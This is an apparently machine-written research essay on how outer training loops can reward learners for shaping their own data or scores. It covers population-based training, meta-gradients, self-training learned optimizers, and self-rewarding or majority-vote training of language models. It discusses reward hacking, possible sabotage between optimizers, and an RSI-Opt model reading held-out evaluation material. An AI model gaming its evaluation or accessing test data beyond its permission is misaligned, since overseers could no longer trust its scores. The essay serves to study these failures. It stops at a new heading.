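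Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* at every step. Its average reward is

$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

The first *p* comes from having cooperated on the previous step. The inner loop treats that step as fixed, so it favors a lower *p*, since raising *p* by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.05. The outer loop compares whole agents over many steps and favors a higher *p*, because the same increase raises the average reward by 0.05.

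Without an outer loop, the learners showed almost none of the unwanted behaviour and passed both tests. With population-based training, large populations often failed. Krueger and colleagues had expected larger populations to do worse because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner that earns a high score by cooperating, and selection then copies that learner. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also made failure more common by giving the outer loop more chances to act. These failures are a problem for any design that relies on rewarding single steps, such as training on a person's approval of each action.

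### Why selection favoured cooperation

One reason is that the outer loop works over a longer period. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE in the outer loop, using it to increase the total reward over the last *T* steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when *T* was more than 1, as expected if the longer period was responsible.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step, using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's policy and its own past. An agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time probably cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its reward on the current one. Its reward on a randomly chosen step averages −0.05, compared with −0.45 for an agent that cooperates 10 percent of the time.

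In one illustration, five agents always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and after each step the best agent's policy replaces the worst agent's. An agent that receives a new policy keeps its own previous action.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 becomes a defector |
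| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | cooperates, −1/2 + 1/2 = 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 stays a cooperator |

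Krueger and colleagues describe steps 1 and 2 and write that the cycle then repeats. Under these rules it does not repeat, and all five agents are cooperating again by step 7, which supports their point better. A lone cooperator among defectors, however, would score −1 on its first step, the lowest score in the group, and the outer loop would replace it immediately. So when selection follows every step, cooperation does best if it is already common. In the actual experiments, agents started with random probabilities of cooperating.

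The correlation can affect behavior even without meta-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used a version that counted only immediate reward and chose a random action 10 percent of the time. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But in three of the five runs they first show, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

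A likely explanation is that the agent keeps correcting itself in the wrong direction. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rises until it switches. It then earns −1/2 for each repeated defection, so the estimate falls and it goes back to cooperating. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07.

Over a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 failed, and in all of them the researchers had given the agent an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and had set its previous action to cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that short-sighted learning isn't a complete safeguard, but it gives little evidence of how often such failures would occur.

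### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. In the dilemma, the benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. If that benefit arrives with probability *q*, a learner that cooperates with probability *p* earns an average of

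$$q - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Cooperating now only lowers a learner's own score relative to the others', so the outer loop favours defection, as the inner loop does.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without meta-learning, and Q-learning passed every time. The exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time. Chance may partly explain this, because a small population that copies its best members so often can soon descend entirely from one lucky learner.

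The method was much less useful in the simulated news service, which had ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type. How much the article interested them also affected how likely they were to return. Twenty recommenders, each with its own user base, learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop copied the more accurate ones every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without the outer loop.

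Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Higher accuracy alone might have explained the greater change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong learners could act on the incentive.

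Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. It mainly slowed learning in the runs without population-based training. The copies of the news service began with the same users but soon diverged, so a recommender kept moving to audiences that needed different recommendations. Context swapping works best when the copies stay interchangeable, and they usually become less interchangeable when the service changes its users.

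### Population-based training since 2020

No one seems to have directly replicated these tests. Research on how models affect their own data has continued under the name performative prediction. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a system for prioritizing patients that changes which patients come to a hospital. Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies environments that change both because of the model and for outside reasons. It analyses when methods such as repeated retraining can keep up with these changes, not whether an outer loop favours models that make their data easier to predict.

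Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel on tasks that a program or a fixed judge could check. When a copy fell far enough behind, it received the weights of a stronger one. On logic puzzles, the population reached a final average accuracy of 76.4 percent from poor starting settings, compared with 40.9 percent for independent learners. From well-tuned settings, the averages were 77.6 percent for the population and 75.4 percent for independent learners.

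The outer loop selected on a fixed set of validation tasks, separate from the training tasks and the final test. A model's answer to one puzzle doesn't change the next puzzle, so this setup lacks the carry-over that Krueger and colleagues built into their tests.

The outer loop could also influence the score by changing the evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words during validation and testing. The independent learners kept theirs fixed. A copy could therefore beat its peers because of a better temperature instead of better weights. That gain is real if people use the model at the same temperature, but it makes the training methods harder to compare. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave independent learners the population's typical final settings. These learners improved but still did worse than the population, so better settings don't seem to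 explain the whole advantage.

The outer loop can be short-sighted too. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) points out that population-based training compares learners on their performance over one interval, so it discards settings that would have done better later. A longer interval would reduce this problem and give the outer loop fewer chances to select for unwanted behaviour, but it would also give a learner more time to benefit from changing its own training conditions.

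### Tuning the discount factor with meta-gradients

Population-based training selects among complete learners, whereas a meta-gradient measures how a small change in a learning rule would have affected the learner's later performance. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used one to tune the discount factor γ, which makes a reward *k* steps away count γ*ᵏ* times as much as an immediate one, and λ, which controls how much the training targets rely on the learner's own predictions.

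Let θ be the learner's weights, η the settings that the outer loop can tune, and τ a stretch of experience. The inner loop makes an ordinary update:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta)$$

The outer loop then tests the new weights on another stretch of experience, τ′, using fixed settings η′. If *J*′ is the outer objective, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dJ'}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ'}{d\theta'} \times \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

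The tuned settings can therefore affect the result only by changing the weights. This matters because some settings make the target easier to predict. If rewards are rare and γ falls to 0, a network can predict its target almost perfectly by always outputting 0. An outer objective that used the tuned γ might reward that change, but one with a fixed discount still counts later rewards.

On 57 Atari games, with a fixed outer discount of 0.995, tuning the discount γ raised the median score from 211.9 to 267.9 percent of human performance. Tuning λ as well raised it to 292.9 percent. The method worked only when the learner's networks received γ's current value as an input. Without it, the score fell to 183 percent, below the score with no tuning. Changing γ changes the quantity the networks have to predict, which makes their old predictions wrong. This is instability rather than hijacking, because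 the resulting interference between the weights and the discount benefits neither.

Later versions let the outer loop tune more of the learning rule. In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020), Zahavy, Xu and colleagues tuned 21 settings but kept the original loss, with fixed settings, as the main part of the outer objective. Their best agent raised the median Atari score from 243 to 364 percent, though some of the improvement came from extra learning tasks. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes an agent that learned its whole inner objective, helped by an added rule that encouraged consistent predictions.

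### A discount factor that biased its own test

The fixed outer discount is not enough if the outer loop relies on a learned critic, a network that predicts future reward. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found that existing methods trained the critic with the tuned discount γ and then used its predictions in the outer objective, which needs predictions based on the fixed discount γ′. The outer objective should value a step by

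$$r + \gamma'\,V^{\gamma'}(s')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V*(*s*′) is the critic's prediction for the next state. Existing methods used *V*^γ(*s*′) instead.

Suppose γ′ is 0.99 and γ is currently 0.9. The agent can take a reward of 1 now or move to a state from which a reward of 5 is 20 steps away. With a critic trained on γ′, the second choice is worth 0.99 × 0.99²⁰ × 5, or about 4.05. With the critic trained on γ, it appears to be worth 0.99 × 0.9²⁰ × 5, or about 0.60. A low γ therefore leads the outer loop to favour the immediate reward, and so to favour the low values of γ that make the agent short-sighted.

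Bonnet and colleagues tested this in a simple environment where the best policy waits for a distant reward. They started γ at 0.95, which they knew was too low. Two standard methods failed to raise it, and the agents settled on short-sighted policies. Both methods solved the task when the researchers added a separate critic for the outer discount. In the game Snake, starting from a γ of 0.8, agents reached the maximum score with or without the separate critic, but learned faster with it.

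This comes closer to credit hijacking than anything in the 2020 tests. A learned setting lowered the scores of its alternatives by changing the critic that helped judge them, and so it persisted. The starting values exaggerated the effect, and the good Atari results show that the bias doesn't always stop a meta-gradient from working. Still, the experiment shows that an outer objective needs both a fixed formula and inputs that are independent of what it judges.

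### Learning the whole update rule

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) used an outer loop to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The resulting rule worked on Atari games even though it was trained only on toy environments. Google DeepMind published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature* in 2025. In DiscoRL, a neural network replaces the hand-written loss function and determines how agents update their policies and predictions (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *disco rl*). Some of these predictions have no predefined meaning, so the outer loop can find new uses for them.

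Gaspard (2026) compares the network in *GREMLIN* to a teacher. The network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The outer loop traces the effect of these targets through the agent's updates and adjusts the network so that agents earn more reward. The frozen network is then used to train new agents from scratch.

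The teacher is judged by the reward from the games, which it can't alter. Its targets can be strange or even inaccurate as long as the agents end up playing better. DeepMind trained the final version, Disco103, on 103 games and found that it also worked in games it had not trained on. Keeping the teacher from altering the reward doesn't hide the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied, which is to get more reward by changing the surroundings. In a game, a good teacher should get agents to do this. If the training environments were news services scored on accuracy, the same outer loop could favour a teacher whose agents drove users away to raise their accuracy.

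Gaspard trained a small teacher on 16 randomly generated games. New agents did better with it than with an untrained teacher on all 26 games tested, but DQN, a standard neural network version of Q-learning, scored higher on most of them. Results also varied widely between agents. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the average of 150 with the untrained teacher.

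*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tests how Disco103, a learned rule, copes when a game's controls suddenly reverse. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change. But the two methods had different amounts of memory for old experience, which the reversal had made misleading. When Luo gave both the same amount, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, so its original lead came from a difference in the data the methods were using.

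Credit is even harder to divide when an agent learns alongside a partner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) measured a team's reward before and after training, then paired the trained agent with an untrained version of its partner. In a navigation task, training raised the team's reward by 1.066, but with the untrained partner, the reward was 0.119 lower than before training. The team's gain therefore came from the partner's improvement and the two agents' adaptation to each other.

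Luo and Li also tried breaking the feedback between the two learners by training the partner on data from a separate copy of the environment. In longer navigation runs, this raised the agent's success with unfamiliar partners from 46 to 56 percent. In a task where simulated robots shield one another from the wind, it made performance much worse, especially when the robots had stronger physical effects on each other. Breaking this kind of feedback can therefore remove useful learning as well as unwanted learning.

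Other researchers have language models write learning rules as code. *DiscoGen* (2026) reports that the models often failed to produce reliable algorithms, in many cases because the code fitted only the training datasets, for example by assuming data of a particular size. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that tests each proposed rule with full training runs in several environments. Full runs avoid the short-horizon bias of judging a rule on its first few updates, which also affects learned optimizers, but the compute they require limits how many rules the search can try.

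## Learned optimizers that train themselves

A learned optimizer is a neural network that computes weight updates in place of a hand-written rule such as Adam. Its own weights also have to be trained, and another learned optimizer can train them. Researchers at Google tried this in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The first two attempts partly succeeded. In the third, their most powerful optimizer became unstable when it trained a network with the same design as its own.

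### What a learned optimizer computes

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a design that many later optimizers build on. For each weight in the model, a tiny network receives 39 numbers. They include the weight's value, its current gradient, three running averages of past gradients (momenta), a running average of squared gradients, and measures of how long training has lasted. The network has 197 parameters and outputs a direction *d* and a magnitude *m*, which determine the update:

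$$w \leftarrow w - 0.001\,d\,e^{0.001m}$$

If *d* is 2 and *m* is 0, the weight falls by 0.002. Raising *m* to 700 roughly doubles the change. The same tiny network updates every weight, so it can train models much larger than itself. Some designs add a bigger network that processes a whole layer at once and receives the current loss, so it can adjust if training starts to go wrong.

### Learning from whole training runs

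The inner loop uses the optimizer to train a model on a sample task, such as classifying small images. The outer loop then adjusts the optimizer's own weights, φ, to lower an outer loss. This is usually the model's average loss over the run:

$$J(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t)$$

Here θₜ is the model's weights after *t* steps. Computing the gradient of *J* by backpropagation means working back through every step of the run, and small effects multiply from step to step. An effect that grows by 1 percent per step becomes about 440 million times larger over 2,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1 percent per step almost disappears.

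Most of this research therefore uses evolution strategies, which need no backpropagation through the run. The outer loop adds a small random change ε to the optimizer's weights for one run, subtracts it for another, and compares the results:

$$g \approx \frac{J(\phi+\epsilon) - J(\phi-\epsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon$$

where σ is the typical size of the changes. For a single weight with ε and σ both 0.01, outer losses of 1.98 and 2.02 give an estimate of −2, so the outer loop raises that weight. One such estimate is very noisy, and averaging many of them means training many models.

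Shorter runs take less compute but can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one optimizer takes small steps and has a loss of 0.1 + 0.999ᵗ after *t* steps, while another takes large steps and has a loss of 0.3 + 0.99ᵗ. The large steps make faster progress but cope worse with noise in the data. The small steps give a lower loss after 20 steps (1.08 against 1.12) but a much higher one after 200 (0.92 against 0.43), so an outer loop that stops at step 20 picks the worse optimizer for a 200-step run. This is called short-horizon bias, and it can occur even when the optimizer works as intended, because the outer loop measures the loss too early.

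### A finished optimizer trains new ones

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. They began with runs of 240 to 360 steps and later extended them to 10,000. The learned optimizer beat Adam when Adam used one setting for every task, and did about as well as Adam when Adam's settings were chosen by a modest search on each task.

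They then used this finished optimizer instead of Adam in the outer loop to train new optimizers from random weights. For the first 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did with a well-tuned Adam, but then they got worse. Metz and colleagues suggest that the finished optimizer needed training on longer runs, since it had trained only on runs of up to 10,000 steps.

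It also depended on a limit that the researchers set by hand, which kept every value in the outer gradient between −0.1 and 0.1. Without this limit, the new optimizers made no progress, and neither did Adam. The researchers had expected the finished optimizer not to need it, because it had learned its own way of limiting large gradients.

### Ten optimizers train one another

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without any hand-designed ones. They started with ten optimizers with random weights and used members of this population to train other members.

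The researchers selected optimizers using population-based training. About every three hours, they compared two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights. They also kept the winner's trainer, the optimizer that was updating those weights. Half the time, they then replaced the trainer with another chosen at random from the population. An optimizer could therefore spread by doing well on the tasks, and it could remain a trainer if its student did well.

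The population ran for 10 days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, as one would expect of random networks training each other. After several days they matched Adam run with a single setting for all tasks. As the optimizers improved, they trained one another faster, and by the end they outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task.

That last comparison used the same kinds of tasks that the population had trained on, so it doesn't show how well the optimizers handle new ones. Metz and colleagues also don't report results for a population trained by Adam with the same computing budget. The experiment shows that the loop can improve itself from a random start, but not that it is a better way to train an optimizer.

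### VeLO fails to train its own design

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained *VeLO* with far more computing power, about 4,000 TPU-months. They completed every inner training run and judged VeLO only by the final loss, which avoids short-horizon bias. VeLO could therefore make little progress for a while, or even raise the loss, if this led to a better final result. It trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in their main benchmark, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

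They then tested whether VeLO could train other learned optimizers:

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small, older designs on one task each, using evolution strategies | Matched or beat tuned Adam in two of three tests and diverged in the third |
| Small, older designs on one task each, using backpropagation | Matched or beat tuned Adam in all five tests, but less steadily |
| A small, older design on a mixture of image tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
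| VeLO's own design on the same mixture | Diverged |
| The same, with batches four times as large | More stable, but behind tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design at full scale | Improved, then diverged after about 500 steps |
| The 2020 design at full scale | Kept improving |

Metz and colleagues conclude that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach". They think training an optimizer is too different from the tasks VeLO was trained on, although those tasks included some learned optimizers. The larger batches helped, which suggests noise in the outer gradient was part of the problem. The full-scale runs took too much compute to study carefully, so the causes of their failure are less certain.

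An example with a single number shows how an optimizer can be good at its tasks and still fail to train itself. Let the optimizer consist of one step size, *w*, and let 1 be the best value for its tasks. The outer loss is ½*c*(*w* − 1)², where *c* sets how steep it is. If the optimizer applies its own step size to its own training, each update is

$$w \leftarrow w - w\,c\,(w-1)$$

With *c* = 0.5 and a start at 0.01, *w* reaches 0.07 after five steps, 0.41 after ten and almost exactly 1 after twenty. Its progress speeds up as it improves, much as the 2021 population's did. With *c* = 3.2, *w* climbs to 0.62 in three steps, overshoots to 1.37, drops to −0.27, and is at about −490 by step eight. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 would have brought it to 0.98 in ten steps. A step size that suits the tasks can be far too large for the steeper problem of training the optimizer,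 and nobody outside the loop lowers it.

### Cheaper optimizers with less to decide

Later research has concentrated on making learned optimizers more reliable and reducing the compute they need. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained their optimizer, *Celo*, in only 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They first trained the update rule, then froze it and trained a separate network to set the overall step size. Training both together on their small set of tasks gave worse results on new tasks.

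Celo2, from February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train. Its sample tasks were four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, yet it remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues achieved this partly by giving the network less control. The user chooses the step size, and a fixed formula rescales each update to a standard size, so the network controls only the update's direction. On a small language model, rescaling during both outer training and use cut the loss from 3.96 to 3.81. The full version also uses Adam for some parameters.

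In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026), Huang, Thérien and colleagues tackle short-horizon bias more directly with a method called ELO. They point out that outer training usually restarts each model from random weights, so the optimizer keeps training on early steps it already handles well. ELO saves each model at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or reverses, and starts the next run from a saved model four times out of five.

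These later stages are harder, and practising them too soon made outer training unstable. ELO therefore starts by having the optimizer imitate an expert, either AdamW or Muon, another hand-designed optimizer. It then shifts gradually to the task itself:

$$L_{\text{outer}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

with α rising from 0 to 1. For a simple learned optimizer training an image classifier, ELO raised accuracy from 32.1 to 75.2 percent, compared with 74.0 for AdamW. Applied to Celo2's design, it reached 76.4 percent. Muon still had the lowest loss on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and Huang and colleagues note that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

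ELO uses AdamW to train its learned optimizer, whereas the Google researchers tried to make learned optimizers train themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the self-training experiments with these steadier designs. *A Trainable Optimizer* (2025) trains an optimizer and a model at the same time, and proves that, for a simple linear form, both the model's weights and the optimizer's error in approximating the gradient converge. That optimizer has a fixed external target, whereas the 2021 population had only its results on tasks.

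### Was any of this credit hijacking?

In the 2020 and 2022 experiments, the optimizer doing the training had already been trained. It could make its student better or worse, but the student's results didn't change the optimizer's weights, so it had no credit assignment of its own to exploit. Only in the 2021 population could an optimizer's work as a trainer affect its own future.

Even there, the optimizers could only change weights. People had chosen the tasks, the losses and the selection rule, and the optimizers had no way to alter a score. As a further safeguard, the outer loop in the 2020 experiment scored the optimizer on different validation data from the set used to compute the losses it received, so overfitting that set would not have earned it credit.

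The 2021 design left an opening for sabotage. If optimizer A trains optimizer B badly and the researchers later compare the two, A is more likely to win and keep its place. Selection could favour this behaviour without any optimizer planning it, just as it favoured recommenders that drove users away. An optimizer might even have been able to treat rivals differently from ordinary models, because the 2021 design was based on the 2020 design, which used the shape and number of a model's layers as inputs.

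Sabotage was unlikely to benefit A for several reasons. A had only a one-in-nine chance of facing B in any comparison that involved A. The outer gradient rewarded A for training ordinary models well, not for training B badly. Selection would have had to find the behaviour by chance, and with one comparison every three hours, there were only about 80 in ten days. Metz and colleagues report no test for sabotage. Such a test could have each optimizer train both its rivals and similar optimizers from outside the population, then check whether the rivals turn out worse.

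The observed failures look like instability. When VeLO diverged, its student got worse and no component gained anything. Larger batches, simpler students and limits on the gradient all helped, as would be expected if noise and oversized steps caused the failures. This explains why self-training broke down, but it gives little evidence about what a stable loop would select for. The one loop that worked ran once, with small networks, and the researchers published little about it beyond its scores.

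A learned optimizer can also determine which of several equally good solutions a model reaches, an important influence that those scores could miss. In the 2020 paper, Metz and colleagues tested their optimizer on the loss ½(*x* − *y*)², which is zero wherever *x* equals *y*. From the point (3, 1), Adam goes to the nearest solution, (2, 2). The learned optimizer also moved towards the line of solutions, but then drifted along it towards (0, 0), although the loss is no lower there. Small weights often help a model on new data, so this tendency was probably useful, but a score based on loss would be the same anywhere on the line.

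If the model were another optimizer, such a preference could in principle pass from one generation to the next without lowering the score. Unlike gradient hacking, this would not require a model to resist its own updates, because the preference would be in the rule that computes them. No experiment has shown this happening. Metz and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that learned optimizers could cause "alignment drift" in advanced AI, but they do not consider it an immediate danger from their own work.

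### When language models write the optimizer

More recently, *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) had a language model monitor training and rewrite the optimizer's code at up to 20 points during a training run. Between runs, a second copy of the model revised the advice and the library of code that the first copy used. The language model's weights, the second copy's instructions and the scoring rule stayed fixed, so the system improved its knowledge of optimizers but not its method of improving that knowledge.

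The scores in the table measure how far the results exceeded those of a standard recipe, in units of the recipe's normal variation between runs. The model was Claude Opus 5.5. The system never trained on the held-out tasks.

| Version | Three training tasks | Three held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| After one generation | 11.49 | 9.75 |
| After three generations | 13.91 | 7.51 |
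| Final | 14.33 | 8.23 |

The early advice was general, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end. Later versions increasingly recorded recipes for the three training tasks, which probably explains why the held-out scores fell. Each result comes from only three runs per task, so the smaller differences may be chance. The final version still helped a different model, GPT-6.1, whose score on the held-out tasks rose from about 0 to 6.87. This overspecialization is not hijacking, because the system did get better at the tasks that earned it credit.

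Access to the evaluation was harder to control. Before the researchers restricted file access, one of the models revising the advice read the description of a held-out task. They excluded the resulting version and its one descendant from selection, but they acknowledge that summaries in the shared archive could have passed information to other versions. They checked nearly 20,000 logged tool calls and found no other direct reads of held-out material. However, the optimizer code that the models write runs inside the training process, and tool-call logs can't capture everything it does there. Lu and colleagues therefore do not claim to have ruled out manipulation of the evaluator. Unlike VeLO, which could only output changes to weights, a program running beside the evaluation might be able to change the score.

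## Language models trained on their own verdicts

A language model that judges its own answers can influence its score without changing the scoring code. Developers may ask the model to rate each answer, or they may sample many answers and reward the most common one. Neither method requires developers to supply correct answers, which is useful when these are expensive to obtain or nobody knows them. But a model trained only on its own verdicts has no outside test like the fixed-loss tasks on which the learned optimizers of 2021 had to do well.

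### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on its own ratings. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now with instructions to act as a judge, scores the answers.
3. The developers pair higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones.
4. They train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
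5. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that itself uses a language model to compare answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model became better at judging.

Later results on judging were less encouraging. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and invites reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that a self-rewarding judge agreed with humans 63.0, 64.1, 60.2 and 61.5 percent of the time over four rounds. As a remedy, it proposes that the model also judge its own judgments and train on the results. With this change, agreement rose from 57.7 to 66.6 percent, then fell to 63.0 by the fourth round.

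### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote training replaces the written verdict with a count of how often the model gives each answer. It is also called test-time reinforcement learning, because developers can train the model on the same questions they want it to answer.

1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. The program takes the most frequent final answer as the label.
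3. Each sample with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The developers update the model and repeat the process with new samples.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that this reward drives a model toward its most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The update that best balances the reward against this penalty gives

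$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Since *e*^(1/β) is greater than 1, *p* always rises. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.4, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25, and B is correct. If *e*^(1/β) is 2 and the vote always goes to the most probable answer, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
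|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.9985 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

The average reward rises from 0.4 to nearly 1 while accuracy falls from 35 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If A had been correct, the same update would have greatly improved accuracy. In either case, A earns reward because it is frequent, and the reward makes it more frequent. When A is wrong, this loop is credit hijacking, and it requires no planning or tampering.

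The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Under these assumptions, the answer's probability could still level off below 1, and real training takes smaller steps than the formula does. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

The vote can also miss the most probable answer. B would win the first vote about 30 percent of the time with 64 samples but only about 3 percent with 1,000, so a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples stabilize the vote but can't correct a wrong majority.

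Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start close together, random variation in the first few groups of samples usually settles which one wins. In one simulated race, the answer that started second won 30 percent of the time. In the simplest version of their model, its chance depends on the initial gap divided by the square root of the step size, so smaller steps favour the leader. In a real network, updates to the other answers also move the top two, sometimes by different amounts. In their multiple-choice experiments, the initial leader won 68 percent of the time when 64 questions shared weights, compared with 83 percent without sharing. Once an answer reached a probability of 95 percent, it stayed ahead in all 1,792 questions where training continued.

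So B has a chance only early on. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, makes a late recovery even harder. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 90 percent of samples agree, each of them gets a score of +0.33 and each dissenting sample gets −3. At 99 percent agreement, the scores are +0.1 and −9.9. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the penalty for dissent grows without limit as agreement approaches 100 percent, and proposes checking the winning answer with a formal proof instead. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early period when the correct answer survives only in a minority of samples, after which a wrong majority is nearly irreversible.

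### Why voting works at first

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. Later, this reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short responses, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

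The early success is surprising, given how many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation based on the directions of the updates from different problems in Qwen3-4B-Base. Where the majority was right, the updates that correct labels would produce had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 with one another. For the errors that voting introduced, it was only 0.0004. Both numbers are tiny, but training adds up many updates. If *B* updates have the same length and an average similarity of ρ, their sum has a length of about

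$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

times that of a single update. For 145 problems, this is 24.6 for the correct updates and 12.4 for the errors. An error as large as the correct signal on any one problem would therefore be only half as large in the batch.

The errors cancel only if they differ between problems, and some don't. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses the general case, in which a parameter that pushes all answers the same way, such as towards a particular number, is rewarded on every problem. In a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), removing this shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The same adding up across problems that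 favours correct answers early in training can therefore favour a shared bias later.

This may be why small datasets are safer. He and colleagues found that training on them changed the model only locally and avoided collapse even when all its initial majority answers were wrong. In another test, they used a confidence reward to train the model on six problems, one at a time. The highest-reward answer was wrong for most of these problems, but training still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

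### Wrong answers that convince the judge

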